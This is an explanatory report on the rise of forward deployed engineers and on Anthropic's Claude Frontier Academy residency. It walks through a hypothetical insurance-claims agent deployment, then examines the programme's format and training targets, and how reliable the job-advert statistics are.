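# Claude Frontier Academy and the 2026 shortage of engineers who put AI into production

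## What does a forward deployed engineer do?

A forward deployed engineer (FDE) is a software engineer who works inside a customer's organisation to make a product run on the customer's systems and data. The company that sells the product usually pays the engineer. Palantir, an American software company whose early customers were intelligence and defence agencies, made the job known. AI developers adopted it in 2025 and 2026, when they found that, as Rijo put it in *Forward-deployed engineer* (2026), companies were buying AI faster than they could deploy it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers for this kind of work. The trainees work for Anthropic's customers and consulting partners, and those who pass earn the title Frontier Deployed Engineer.

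Most of a forward deployed engineer's work is taking an AI system from pilot to production. A pilot is a limited trial that the business does not yet depend on. In production, the system does real work with real data and users, and someone answers for its failures. A pilot can succeed on one laptop with a folder of tidy documents. The trouble starts when a company has to connect the model to its private data, existing systems and ways of working, the president of the technology careers site Dice told Fore (2026) in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*.

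### A claims agent, step by step

An imaginary home insurer receives 600 small water-damage claims a week, along with some large ones. Its innovation team has built a pilot agent, an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The agent reads the claim form, the photographs and the plumber's invoice, checks them against the policy and proposes a payment. The proposals look right on 50 old claims. The directors want the agent live by spring, and an FDE arrives.

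The directors want the agent to settle every claim. The FDE spends a week beside the claims handlers and learns that large claims depend on a surveyor's visit, which no agent can make, while claims under £2,000 sit for days because a document is missing. The FDE therefore limits the project to the small claims. Choosing a task that is too rare to justify the effort, or whose success nobody can measure, can make the whole project fail. Choosing well takes business knowledge, which comes mostly from listening. According to Rijo, the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate firm that places engineers with OpenAI's customers, starts in a similar way, with a short diagnostic followed by a small number of priority workflows.

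Next the agent needs data. Policies, past claims and letters sit in different databases, each with an owner who can refuse access, and the files contain bank details and sometimes medical notes. OpenAI's job posting *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare*, for work with hospitals and health insurers, makes privacy, authorisation and auditability part of the engineer's own duties. The records also may not match. *The Dirty Secret of Forward Deployed Engineering* (Meurer, 2026) describes one database that labels a customer "customer_id" and another that uses "account_id". Somebody has to find out whether the two numbers identify the same customer before joining the records. At the insurer, a wrong join could result in a claim being paid under someone else's policy. This step takes data engineering and tact with the people who own the databases.

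The insurer's policy system dates from the 1990s and has no interface through which other software can query it. The FDE builds a connector that both reads policies and records payments, and tests what happens when the old system freezes halfway through a payment. It would be quicker to show the agent's proposals on a screen and let the handlers retype them, but Meurer, who worked at Palantir from 2016 to 2021 and now heads agent engineering at the AI start-up Sierra, learned at Palantir that dashboards become less useful over time if people cannot act on the data through them. The project can stop at this stage because the only employee who understood the old system has retired, or because the IT department has barred all changes until the new year. Systems integration is unglamorous and takes a lot of the time. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Orosz guessed from a Google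 advertisement for FDEs in May 2026 that the job would be about a quarter coding, half integration and a quarter meetings.

With the connections in place, the FDE runs an eval, a repeatable test of whether an AI system does a given task well enough. The FDE collects 500 closed claims, asks senior handlers for the right outcome on each, and runs the agent on all of them. Suppose it matches the handlers on 470, or 94%. In 24 of the 30 misses, the agent passed an easy claim to a human, which takes a few minutes each time. In the other six, it proposed to pay for damage that the policy excludes. Six in 500 is 1.2%, or about seven wrong payments a week at this insurer, but with so few errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. The FDE and the claims director therefore need a separate limit for wrong payments, and probably a larger sample. A project can stall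 at this step because no manager will commit to a number, or because the senior handlers disagree about what the policy covers, which better software won't settle. The FDE needs to know some statistics and be able to get a busy director to sign off on a threshold.

The FDE next sets guardrails, which are limits on the agent that hold whatever the model produces. The payment tool rejects anything above £2,000, only a person can refuse a claim, and any mention of injury or fraud sends the file to a handler. OpenAI expects its healthcare FDEs to design review and escalation paths like these, and the start-up Decagon, in *Agent Deployment Engineer*, asks for "layered guardrails and supervisory controls". Human review costs money. If a handler needs 20 minutes for a claim and 15 to check the agent's proposal, the insurer saves only a quarter of the handler's time. The FDE has to include enough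 review to satisfy the compliance officer without losing the business case, which takes good judgment about risk and a working knowledge of insurance rules.

Then the customer's security team asks where the data travels, who can log in, what the logs record, and what the agent does if a claimant hides an instruction to the model inside an uploaded invoice. In *Forward deployed engineers*, Nazarova (2026) describes a customer whose security team announced after the contract was signed that it could run software only on Amazon's cloud. If the product runs somewhere else, an engineer has to move it. Nazarova's firm, Evil Martians, sells this kind of engineering, so she has a reason to make it look difficult, but such requirements are ordinary. This work takes knowledge of cloud infrastructure and the patience to answer a long questionnaire in writing.

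The last stage is the handover, which takes teaching and persuasion. The FDE teaches handlers where the agent tends to fail, because those who have seen one absurd proposal may recheck every later one, which would erase the savings. The FDE also presses the insurer to name an owner who will rerun the evals when the policy wording changes or a newer model replaces the old one. *The Palantirization of Everything*, by the venture capital firm a16z, lists a lack of internal ownership among the common reasons AI projects stall. OpenAI judges its FDEs partly by how far customers adopt what they build, so a working system that nobody uses counts as a failure.

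### Where the title came from

According to Hollands (2026) in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, the forward deployed engineer originated in 2011, when Palantir gave that title to its solutions engineers and integration engineers, who rank low in most software companies. Palantir also called them "Deltas", after the US Army's Delta Force. Hollands, who writes for a16z, thinks the new name attracted strong engineers who might otherwise have looked down on dealing with clients.

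Other accounts put the beginning earlier. Fourth Age, a consultancy that partners with Palantir, dates the title back about two decades in *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?*, and Meurer starts her history of the role in 2008. In *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng also goes back about two decades, to government sites with secure networks cut off from the outside. Engineers couldn't repair software on those networks from California, so they had to travel to the sites.

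In Meurer's history, the job gained new duties over time without losing the earlier ones. In the early years FDEs mostly kept installations running, and her comic example is an email at two in the morning reporting that someone has unplugged the server again. By about 2012 the software was stable but customers' data was still in 20 different places, so FDEs connected it. By 2016 they were building custom applications on top, and around 2020 they began teaching customers to build their own. Meurer joined only in 2016, so her account of the earlier years is second-hand, but the duties she lists closely match the insurer's project.

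### How the job differs from its neighbours

An ordinary software engineer builds a feature for all customers. Rijo reports that Palantir internally described its product engineers' work as "one capability, many customers" and the work of its forward deployed engineers, called Deltas, as "one customer, many capabilities".

A solutions engineer helps win the sale by giving demonstrations and answering technical questions. The FDE, in Nazarova's description, arrives after the contract is signed, writes production code in the customer's environment and stays until the customer is live. University of Kentucky's *Forward Deployed Engineer Interview* (2026), a careers guide, makes the same distinction and adds that sales engineers carry a sales quota while FDEs do not. But in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, Orosz (2025) found start-ups that send FDEs to customers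 who have not yet decided to buy. OpenAI also employs people who help customers after the sale but are not FDEs, whom its *AI Deployment Engineer* calls "trusted advisors". Writing production code therefore probably distinguishes FDEs better than working after the sale does.

The difference between an FDE and a consultant is disputed. Fourth Age argues that a strategy consultant presents a plan and an IT consultant follows somebody else's, while an FDE is responsible for the result. In *Who are Palantir FDEs?*, a thread on Palantir's user forum, Denis asked whether the title was just a brand name for solution engineers. Someone who had been a Palantir FDE for 14 years answered that the point was to bring lessons from the field back into the product. Until 2016, Palantir had more FDEs than software engineers, according to Orosz, and Rijo writes that its Foundry platform then incorporated much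 of what they had built for single customers.

Orosz has become more sceptical. In 2025 he saw a mixture of product work and customer work at OpenAI. By May 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both setting up separate companies to employ FDEs, he thought the role would soon be indistinguishable from that of a consultant or solutions architect. He has a point, since an engineer in a separate company has less chance to change the product. But the Palantir veteran on the forum, who also dislikes the relabelling of consultants, was most excited by the FDE teams that customers set up for themselves. Those engineers don't work alongside a vendor's product team either, but they do have access to the people who run the business.

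### What AI added

Conventional software mostly gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can test a function and trust it until someone changes the code. A language model may treat the same insurance claim differently on two runs, and a new version of the model may fail where the old one passed, so engineers need a different way to decide when the work is finished. Nazarova, who reviewed current postings, reports that OpenAI's FDEs agree on the evals with the customer and ship when the agent passes them. In the healthcare posting, OpenAI also refers to launch criteria and acceptance thresholds specific to each customer. The insurer's contract would now set a maximum rate of wrong payments on an agreed set of claims, where it might once have listed features.

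Testing also continues after launch. A regression test checks that something that used to work, or that an engineer has fixed, still works. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, audits samples of live conversations and turns each mistake into a test that runs before every release, according to Nazarova. *The Agent Development Life Cycle* (Reneau-Wedeen, 2025), a talk by a Sierra product manager, presents this loop as the main source of a reliable agent. Suppose a claimant sends photographs of two different kitchens and the insurer's agent pays anyway. A handler notices, the engineer adds the file to the test set, and no later version goes live until it catches the mismatch. According to Sierra's *Simulations*, the company's customers run more than 35,000 tests a day on simulated conversations. Anthropic's postings for technical staff who work with customers now list experience with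 evaluation frameworks and transcript analysis alongside Python.

The other new part of the job is building reusable components for agents. Anthropic expects its FDEs to deliver "MCP servers, sub-agents, and agent skills". An MCP server connects a model to an outside system through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A sub-agent handles one part of a larger task, and a skill is a package of instructions for a recurring job. Once the insurer has an MCP server for its old policy system, the next agent can use it too. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a London job posting, similarly includes turning working patterns into tools and playbooks for others.

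This kind of reuse matters to the economics. Bai (2026), in *Forward Deployed Engineering 101*, warns that a team that writes everything from scratch for each customer ends up maintaining dozens of separate codebases. He calls such a team a "dev shop", which is a respectable business but a different one. Bai, who works at Anthropic and previously worked at Palantir, also gives a simple rule that a seller needs FDEs only when its product is very technical and its buyer is not. GitHub sells complicated software to programmers, who can manage without FDEs. An oil company that buys a platform for building applications often can't, and the same goes for an insurer that buys access to a language model.

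### Why few people can do all of it

Avallon AI's *Founding Forward Deployed Engineer* is a real posting for a job similar to the one in the example. The start-up, which makes agents for insurance claims, wants one person to program, query databases, write prompts and work directly with customers.

Bai defines an FDE as a "customer-facing software engineer", and insists that a candidate meet the normal hiring standard for engineers and also be someone the company would trust in front of a customer. Each added requirement shrinks the pool of candidates. If one applicant in five codes well enough, one in five understands the customer's business and one in five can persuade, and these abilities are unrelated, only one in 125 has all three. The real share is surely higher, because abilities tend to go together, but careers often develop one ability and neglect the others. Software companies mostly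 promote engineers for technical depth and keep them away from customers. Consultancies reward people for managing clients, and those people write less code each year.

Outsiders underrate how much persuasion the job takes. The insurer's database owners, IT department, security team, claims director and handlers could each stop the project, and none of them reports to the FDE.

Employers make the shortage worse when they expect one person to have every kind of experience. Meurer's spoof job advertisement calls for eight years as a staff engineer, six in direct sales and four as a solutions architect, ideally with some teaching as well. Real postings are less demanding. OpenAI wants six years of relevant experience for the healthcare job but requires neither clinical credentials nor previous work as an FDE, and Orosz found Palantir hiring people barely a year out of university. Developers'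 preferences also contribute to the shortage. Orosz suspects that experienced developers who like building products will see the job as a step down.

It is unclear whether a course can supply the combination. One participant in the forum thread, who does not work at Palantir, told Denis that people grow into the role from software, data or consulting, and that no bootcamp can replace the experience. Palantir's work with Airbus is some evidence to the contrary. Meurer says it enabled thousands of Airbus engineers to do forward deployed engineering on Foundry, though she gives no measure of how well they did it.

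## What has Anthropic promised, and how does the Academy work?

Anthropic made its $100 million commitment on 2 October 2026, when it opened Claude Frontier Academy (the Academy). According to the launch announcement, *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026), the company aims to train 10,000 Frontier Deployed Engineers by the end of 2027, to the same skill standard as its own engineers. Only the money is a commitment, so Anthropic could miss the training target without breaking a promise.

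Anthropic named eight employers with engineers in the first cohorts. Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey are consultancies, and will presumably use the new skills mostly for their clients. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the investment bank Morgan Stanley and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk can use them on their own systems. Shambhavi, who heads go-to-market strategy for Anthropic's partnerships, told the trade magazine CRN that small specialist consultancies can take part too (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency*).

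The Academy covers several kinds of training, and Anthropic expects to add programmes for executives and other office workers. Its first programme is the Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency, which consists of four days of teaching and testing followed by 12 weeks leading a real project. The announcement assigns the $100 million to the Academy as a whole, but Steve Corfield, Anthropic's global head of business development and partnerships, told Millward (2026), "We're putting $100 million into the frontier residency" (*Anthropic’s Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers*). This money is separate from the $100 million that CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push* reported, which went to a network of firms that install Claude for others. It is also separate from the initial $150 million for Anthropic's *Claude Corps*, a scheme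 run with the education nonprofit CodePath.

The names are easy to mix up. Anthropic shortens Frontier Deployed Engineer to FDE, which is also the usual abbreviation for the general job. Claude Academy, without the "Frontier", is a free website. The Anthropic Residency is a separate programme that pays senior scientists and engineers to do AI research for between six weeks and six months.

### From nomination to badge

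Suppose the home insurer wants one of its own engineers, rather than an outside FDE, to run the water-damage project. She can't apply to the residency herself. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers* that only employers can nominate people. The insurer would start by asking its contact at Anthropic.

Anthropic wants hands-on senior software engineers, though they don't need to have built an agent before. Its criteria for selecting residents include a grasp of engineering fundamentals, communication skills, experience of building with large language models and a record of helping other people adopt AI. These cover most of the rare mix of skills an FDE needs, so the Academy isn't turning beginners into FDEs. Corfield told Millward that technical understanding and business understanding are prerequisites, and that the programme aims to "Claude-ify those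 other bits". The supply of suitable nominees could therefore limit the Academy as much as the number of seats does.

Each nominee also needs a named Claude project to lead afterwards. The insurer would have to name a project such as "an agent that proposes payments on water-damage claims under £2,000". Shambhavi told Millward that people who gave feedback on the programme had consistently asked for this link to actual work, and called it the heart of the residency. An employer that has to name a project before it gets a seat has probably found a manager who wants the result. The requirement is harder to interpret for a consultant at Accenture or Deloitte, whose most valuable projects belong to clients. A client would have to agree to let someone still in training build its system.

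Residents attend in person in San Francisco, New York or London. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude砸1亿美元办培训班，你的第一张AI文凭要来了？*, a Chinese financial news article describing the programme's own web page, Anthropic engineers and licensed instructors teach them in small classes with people from other companies. Over three days the class builds a Claude system for one simulated company, from the first brief through the security review to the handover. The skills the programme lists closely match the stages of the insurer's project, from choosing a problem worth solving to teaching colleagues to use the result. Three days is enough to practise the decisions, but it leaves little room for the waiting and negotiating that fill much of a real project, such as a month of waiting for a database owner to answer emails.

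On the fourth day, each engineer takes a graded practical on a scenario the class has not seen. Ram Ramalingam, who leads software and platform engineering at Accenture, told CRN that he approves of this format because it assesses engineers on a simulated deployment rather than on technical skills in isolation. Those who pass get a first badge, which Kanchwala and 华尔街见闻 call Claude Resident Engineer and Millward calls "Claude FDE Resident status".

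The unfamiliar scenario matters because Claude can do much of the coursework. 华尔街见闻 cites a study that Anthropic published in January 2026, in which 52 developers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar Python library called Trio. One group could use AI to help write the code, and the other wrote it by hand. In a quiz right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was small, it tested people immediately, and the Academy's residents are more experienced than most of the participants. The results still give Anthropic a good reason to examine residents on something other than the system they have just built with AI help.

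A new scenario may not be enough for long. Anthropic used to give job applicants a programming task that explicitly allowed AI, until Claude Opus 4.5, with some human hints, came close to the best human result within the two-hour limit. Anthropic then replaced it with a task built on more unusual instructions and constraints. It will need to keep writing new scenarios for the Academy because the same problem will arise there, and because, if Accenture sends engineers month after month, those who have taken the practical will tell their colleagues what was in it.

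The engineer then returns to the insurer and leads the claims project for 12 weeks. Anthropic's engineers support residents as a cohort, and residents can also ask one another for help. A course cannot imitate this project, because the insurer's 1990s policy system and sceptical claims handlers are real. The result depends partly on luck. A resident who starts in October may find that the IT department has barred all changes until the new year, and lose several of her 12 weeks.

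At the end she takes an assessment, and only those who pass earn the Claude Frontier Deployed Engineer badge. Anthropic expects to award the first badges in early 2027, which fits the timetable, since an engineer who started in the week after the launch would finish around New Year. It is unclear how far the assessors will judge the engineer and how far the project. If they require a working system in production, some capable people will fail because their employers were slow. Without that requirement, some badge holders will never have taken a system live, which would be worse for anyone who hires based on the badge, because it is supposed to certify that skill.

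### How far the medical comparison goes

Anthropic modelled the residency on the training of doctors. After medical school, doctors spend years treating hospital patients under the supervision of senior doctors, and take exams before practising alone. The Academy likewise admits qualified engineers, has practitioners teach them on realistic cases, then gives them real work under supervision and tests them before awarding the title.

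The comparison with a medical residency fits the Academy's method but overstates its scale. A residency in the United States lasts at least three years, about 13 times as long as the Academy's 12 weeks. In that time, a junior doctor sees hundreds of patients and learns how differently the same illness can present. A resident at the Academy leads one project at one company. If the insurer's engineer later moves to a hospital or a bank, she will know how a deployment generally goes but will have no experience with that kind of customer.

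Supervision differs too. A senior doctor works in the same building as the junior one, can go and see the patient, and shares responsibility for the outcome. Anthropic's engineers support a whole group from outside. They may not have permission to look at the insurer's claims data, and the insurer is responsible if the agent pays the wrong people. The hospital that trains a doctor also usually doesn't set the specialist exam, whereas Anthropic does the training, sets the exam and sells the product.

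Twelve weeks may nevertheless be enough for this group. The residents are senior engineers, and most will know their employer's systems far better than a visiting FDE would. They mainly lack experience in making a language model work reliably and in getting a whole organisation to accept it. They could learn a good deal of that by completing one project with someone experienced to ask.

### 10,000 engineers in 65 weeks

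The end of 2027 is about 65 weeks after the launch. Each engineer needs 13 weeks, one for the teaching and the practical and 12 for the project, so the last entrants must start by the beginning of October 2027. That leaves 52 weeks of intake. To reach ten thousand people, Anthropic needs about 192 new residents every week if everybody passes. If 70% pass, it needs nearly 14,300 entrants, or about 275 a week.

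The pace depends on what Anthropic means by "train", which it has not defined. The word could include people who have only started or who finished and failed. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic invests $100m to train AI engineers*, and Kanchwala both wrote that the company aims to "certify" 10,000 people, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers*, put the number at more than 10,000. Counting only people who pass is the more natural reading, because Anthropic promised 10,000 Frontier Deployed Engineers, and people must pass to receive that title.

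| What has to happen by the end of 2027 | Weeks of intake | Entrants needed per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 engineers start the programme | 65 | 154 |
| 10,000 finish it, and nobody drops out | 52 | 192 |
| 10,000 earn the badge, at a 70% pass rate | 52 | 275 |
| 10,000 earn the badge at 70%, with intake starting only in January 2027 | 39 | 366 |

The last row allows for a slow start, because the residency is still in early access, a limited opening phase, and new programmes rarely run at full speed straight away. It leaves out the engineers who began in autumn 2026, so it slightly overstates the task. Even so, each slow early month increases the number of engineers the programme must take on later.

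Classroom space is probably the easier part. With 25 people in a class, 275 entrants a week would mean 11 classes, or nearly four in each of the three cities. Anthropic can license more instructors and open more locations, and Corfield says he wants the programme to reach every region. There is plainly demand outside the current cities. Corfield told Millward (2026), in *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Claude Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*, that an event in Bengaluru meant to certify 5,000 people had a waiting list of 29,000.

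Support during the 12 weeks will be harder to expand. At 275 entrants a week, up to 3,300 residents would be leading projects at the same time. Giving each of them one hour a week with an Anthropic engineer would take more than 80 engineers working full time. Anthropic also needs these scarce engineers for its own customers, and in August Corfield described it as "a small organization from a head count perspective". Supporting residents in groups would take fewer hours, but a group session is less useful to someone whose connector has failed in a way nobody else in the group has seen.

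### Why 10,000?

When Millward asked how Anthropic had arrived at the number, Corfield said that these engineers combine deep technical understanding, business understanding and the drive to do something transformational with new technology, and that few people have all three. He contrasted the residency with other companies' announcements that they would train a million people or "5 billion", and wondered what those companies were actually doing. He wants customers who see the title to trust that the person can transform their business.

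This argument supports training many engineers thoroughly, but it isn't a reason to choose 10,000 over 3,000 or 30,000. Corfield gave no estimate of how many such engineers companies need, how many already exist or how many Anthropic can teach. A few weeks earlier he had told Millward that "millions of people" would need training, but he meant everyone who works with the technology, not just engineers who lead deployments. Ten thousand looks like a round number that would attract notice and still seem credible for a selective programme. Anthropic calls it a first step, according to Kanchwala.

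The number is also hard to reconcile with another of Corfield's aims. He said Anthropic was making its exams hard and "tricky to pass" because it wants a very high bar. A harder exam lowers the pass rate, so more people must start. At a 50% pass rate, the Academy would need about 385 entrants a week, twice as many as if everyone passed. If it falls behind in the middle of 2027, the easiest way to catch up will be to pass more people.

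### Anthropic's other courses and certificates

Anthropic was already training far more people, in much less depth, before the Frontier Academy opened. Its widest programme is Claude Academy, a free website. Anthropic announced the site on 20 August 2026, and it had 19 courses and 32 tutorials the next day, according to *Claude Academy is live* (Vonk, 2026). By early October it had 27 courses and about 8 million visitors, according to Millward. *Anthropic*, Stanford University IT's study guide for the university's staff and students, combines seven of the courses into a track of about sixteen and a half hours, from a first conversation with Claude to connecting it to other tools.

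Vonk was more interested in the research behind the courses than in the courses themselves. The research found that people check an AI's output less as it starts to look finished, which is dangerous for someone approving insurance payments. A course can warn engineers about this habit, but they are more likely to break it after a polished but wrong answer causes trouble on one of their own projects.

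Anthropic issues certificates at several levels with the education company Pearson. The Associate certificate covers everyday use of Claude, the Developer certificate covers building applications, and the professional Architect certificate covers integration, governance and evaluation at the scale of a large company. Consultants can also earn Anthropic's Claude Partner Badge for Claude Code, its coding agent, by taking eight courses and a final scenario-based assessment. The coursework includes documents that a real customer would want, such as answers to a security questionnaire. This appears to overlap with the residency, but a candidate can earn the badge without dealing with a customer's security team.

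Anthropic had issued about 85,000 certificates by the end of August 2026 and more than 175,000 by 2 October, an increase of roughly 20,000 a week. That is about a hundred times the pace that the residency needs if everybody passes. However, one person can hold several certificates. In August, about 75,000 consultants held the 85,000 certificates. If that ratio was the same in October, around 154,000 people held the 175,000.

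The company counts that go with these totals are not comparable. In August Anthropic said the 85,000 certificates were spread across nearly 2,000 partner companies, or more than 40 per company. In October it said the 175,000 were spread across 46,000 companies, or fewer than four per company. The October figure probably counts something else, because 44,000 companies are very unlikely to have gained their first certified employee in a month. It may include every registered member of the Claude Partner Network, with or without certified employees, since the network already had about 42,000 in August. Anthropic may also have begun to include its customers' staff. Either way, the two figures don't show that certified people have spread to 23 times as many companies.

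Basecamp is the closest precedent for the residency. It is an immersive course based on the curriculum Anthropic uses for its own applied AI staff, who help customers use Claude, and it is also open to Anthropic's partners. About 4,000 people had completed it by October. This is decent evidence that Anthropic can teach thousands of people in person or close to it, as it must in the first four days of the residency. It is weaker evidence about the next 12 weeks, when residents have to lead a project to completion with Anthropic's support, because Basecamp doesn't require that.

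Geoffroy Pajot, an Academy participant who heads AI partnerships at Capgemini, told CRN that his clients don't ask about certification counts or training volume and want people who know first-hand how to solve real problems. Capgemini sells the services of such people, so he has a commercial interest in saying this. But with 175,000 certificates in circulation, a badge that requires a real project might distinguish a consultant from competitors in a way that another certificate no longer does.

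### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic has not published a budget for the $100 million. The money could pay for instructors, venues and the time of its own engineers. It could also include free use of Claude for residents' projects, which would cost Anthropic less than the list price. The announcement is consistent with either a pledge of $100 million in cash or one that counts credits at full price, though the cash pledge would be considerably more generous.

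Anthropic has not said whether employers pay a fee. If they do, the $100 million may be the programme's cost before subtracting that income. Employers otherwise give up fairly little. Each loses a senior engineer for four days, plus travel, and she then works on a project the employer wanted anyway.

Anthropic has not published a pass rate for the practical or the final assessment, which is unsurprising for a programme this new. A rate near 100% would suggest that selection, more than the exam, determines who qualifies. Even a lower rate would not show how much the teaching contributed, because employers nominate their strongest people and give them projects with a sponsor. Measuring that would require comparing residents with similar engineers who led similar projects without the Academy, and Anthropic has announced no such comparison.

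Anthropic has also not said whether engineers must stay with the employer that nominated them. Companies often ask staff to repay the cost of an expensive course if they leave within a year or two. The insurer might well want such a clause, since its engineer will return with a badge on her profile that other insurers can see. Any such terms would probably be between her and the insurer.

No enrolment figures seem to have come out since the launch either. On 2 October, Anthropic described the first cohorts as already under way, and its list of announcements for the rest of that month includes nothing more about the Academy. Engineers who started in the week after the launch were about eight weeks into their projects by early December 2026.

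## How scarce are these engineers, and what are firms paying for them?

Economists speak of a shortage when employers want more people at the going wage than are able and willing to work for it. If companies want 12,000 FDEs at $150,000 a year but only 8,000 qualified people will take the job, the shortage is 4,000. If the going rate rises to $200,000, some companies will decide the work isn't worth it, and some engineers in other jobs will apply. The shortage ends when the two numbers meet, even if employers still find the engineers expensive. If a company then offers only $150,000, its failure to attract applicants isn't evidence of a shortage.

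Shortages can still last for years, because companies hesitate to pay a new FDE more than existing colleagues, who would then ask for the same, and because engineers need time to learn the job. During a shortage, pay should rise faster than in similar jobs, vacancies should stay open longer, and employers should start hiring people away from one another. Most of the public evidence on FDEs consists of counts of job adverts, which are a weaker sign of a shortage because an occupation can grow fast and still have plenty of applicants.

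### Counting adverts

Lightcast, which collects and analyses job adverts, found more than 11 times as many adverts for FDEs in January to August 2026 as in the same months of 2025, a rise of over 1,000%. Adverts for all technology jobs rose 13%. Fore, who published both figures, adds that on 30 August The New York Times reported similar growth on LinkedIn and Indeed.

Many articles instead quote a rise of 729%. LeadDev's *The rise of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE)* (2026) attributes it to data that the job site Indeed shared with Business Insider. Exponent's careers guide, *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), gives the underlying figures of 643 FDE postings on Indeed in April 2025 and 5,330 in April 2026.

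The percentage growth in FDE adverts is so high largely because the starting number was small. FDE adverts grew by 4,687, while an occupation with 100,000 adverts that grew by 13% would add 13,000, nearly three times as many. The percentage will also fall if the yearly increase stays the same, which could be misreported as a slowdown. If Indeed gains another 4,687 FDE adverts in the year to April 2027, growth will drop to 88%, and the same increase a year later would be 47%.

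Indeed's figures put Indian postings for forward deployed engineers in June 2026 at about 19 times their level a year earlier (IANS, *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold*, 2026). The multiple fell to nearly 16 in July and a little over six in August. Indeed says demand moderated after June, but the multiple would also fall if Indian employers had started using the title in the summer of 2025. For example, if there had been 50 adverts in June 2025 and 150 in August 2025, the multiples of 19 and six would mean 950 adverts in June 2026 and 900 in August, a drop of about 5%.

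Another common figure is Nazarova's count of more than 7,300 US postings in the first nine months of 2026, or about 810 a month. It is hard to reconcile with Indeed's 5,330 for April alone. If all of those were new American adverts, only about 2,000 would be left for the other eight months. Indeed's number probably includes adverts still open from earlier months, and it may include other countries or adverts that merely mention the title. Nazarova's count looks narrower. American companies were opening either several hundred or several thousand FDE jobs a month, depending on which count one trusts.

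Even figures from one supplier aren't always consistent. IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* (2025) reports Lightcast's finding that FDE adverts quintupled in 2024. Yet the Lightcast data that Fore reported show about 47 times as many adverts in 2026 as in 2023, and 11 times as many as in 2025. Those ratios imply that 2025 had only about four times as many adverts as 2023, which would be slightly fewer than in 2024. The periods may not match exactly, or Lightcast may have changed which titles it includes. PYMNTS's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Emerge as One of AI’s Fastest-Growing Jobs* quotes the Financial Times as reporting a rise of over 800% between January and September 2025. Multiplying such figures together would be a mistake.

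The recruitment agency Randstad saw more than 400 FDE listings in Singapore in 2025, up from 80 in 2024, according to *The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026). The Straits Times found at least 35 openings on the main job sites and company pages on 12 June 2026. Both numbers can be right because the first covers a whole year, and most of a year's listings will have closed by any given day. Neither count includes larger hiring plans. OpenAI intends to hire or train 200 FDEs in Singapore over the next few years, and the data company Databricks, which had about 30 there, planned to add more than 30 during 2026.

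### Renamed jobs and repeated adverts

A new job title can spread without any new work if firms rename existing jobs. For example, a software company might advertise 100 jobs for solutions engineers and 10 for FDEs. If it renamed half of the solutions jobs the next year, its adverts for FDEs would rise by 500%, from 10 to 60, while its total stayed at 110.

Piotr Kraus, a consultant and former Palantir FDE, told LeadDev that the role is real but the title "might have become a little bit frothy", because many organisations now apply it to anyone who deals with customers and is slightly technical. techscoop's *Why Forward Deployed Engineers Are Becoming the Delivery Layer for Enterprise AI* criticises a job survey for merging several titles into one category. That category could include both an architect who mostly gives advice before a sale and an engineer who spends months building a production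 system.

Francis (2026), in *Forward Deployed Engineer Index 2026*, checked whether the work matches the job title. He read 27 adverts from 19 employers in eight countries, and 22 of them included both direct involvement with customers and responsibility for production code. That is reassuring, but with so few adverts the true share could easily be anywhere between 60% and 90%. He also couldn't tell from the adverts whether an employer had only renamed a job that already involved both.

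Duplicates inflate the counts too. A company may list one vacancy on its own site and on LinkedIn, repeat it for three cities, and give it to two recruiters who advertise it again. Data companies try to remove the copies, but recruiters often leave out the employer's name, which makes copies harder to identify. Duplicates also distort the growth rate if the number of adverts per job changes, and that number probably rises when a job becomes fashionable. If 100 jobs produced 150 adverts last year and 300 jobs produced 900 this year, adverts grew by 500% while jobs grew by 200%.

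A single large employer can also move the total. In May 2026 Google had 1,513 openings for FDEs and OpenAI had 31, according to an article on longform.social. Google's openings equal more than a quarter of Indeed's April count, though some may be the same job offered in several places. Palantir had about four dozen openings in September.

Even if half of the adverts that Indeed gained in a year were renamed jobs or copies, the total would still have risen from 643 to about 2,990, more than four times as many. The same article reports a LinkedIn study in which FDE positions grew 42-fold between 2023 and 2025, compared with 13-fold for AI engineers. Demand has clearly risen several times over, but no public count supports a more exact estimate.

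### The estimate of 2,000 engineers

In July 2026 TechCrunch reported that only 2,000 engineers in the United States could deliver returns from AI. The number comes from *Study: Elite AI Engineer Shortage Fuels Fortune 500 ROI Shortfall*, by the executive search firm Christian & Timbers. Between January and June, the firm mapped more than 17,000 forward-deployed engineers in the country through LinkedIn, professional networks and direct contact. It also interviewed over 300 engineers and more than 250 executives at 180 companies. It then estimated how many of the 17,000 were "elite", meaning that they had repeatedly gone into companies, put AI into production and achieved measurable business results. The firm says it used two methods, one of them an analysis of the 300 engineers, and that both gave about 2,000.

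That is roughly 12% of the FDEs it found. If the 300 were a random sample, a 12% share would be compatible with anything from about 1,400 to 2,600 elite engineers nationwide. They probably weren't random, since people who answer a recruiter's call differ from people who ignore it. Nearly 80% of the elite group had professional backgrounds linked to Palantir. This may be because Palantir trains people well, has had FDEs longer than anyone else, or is where recruiters look first.

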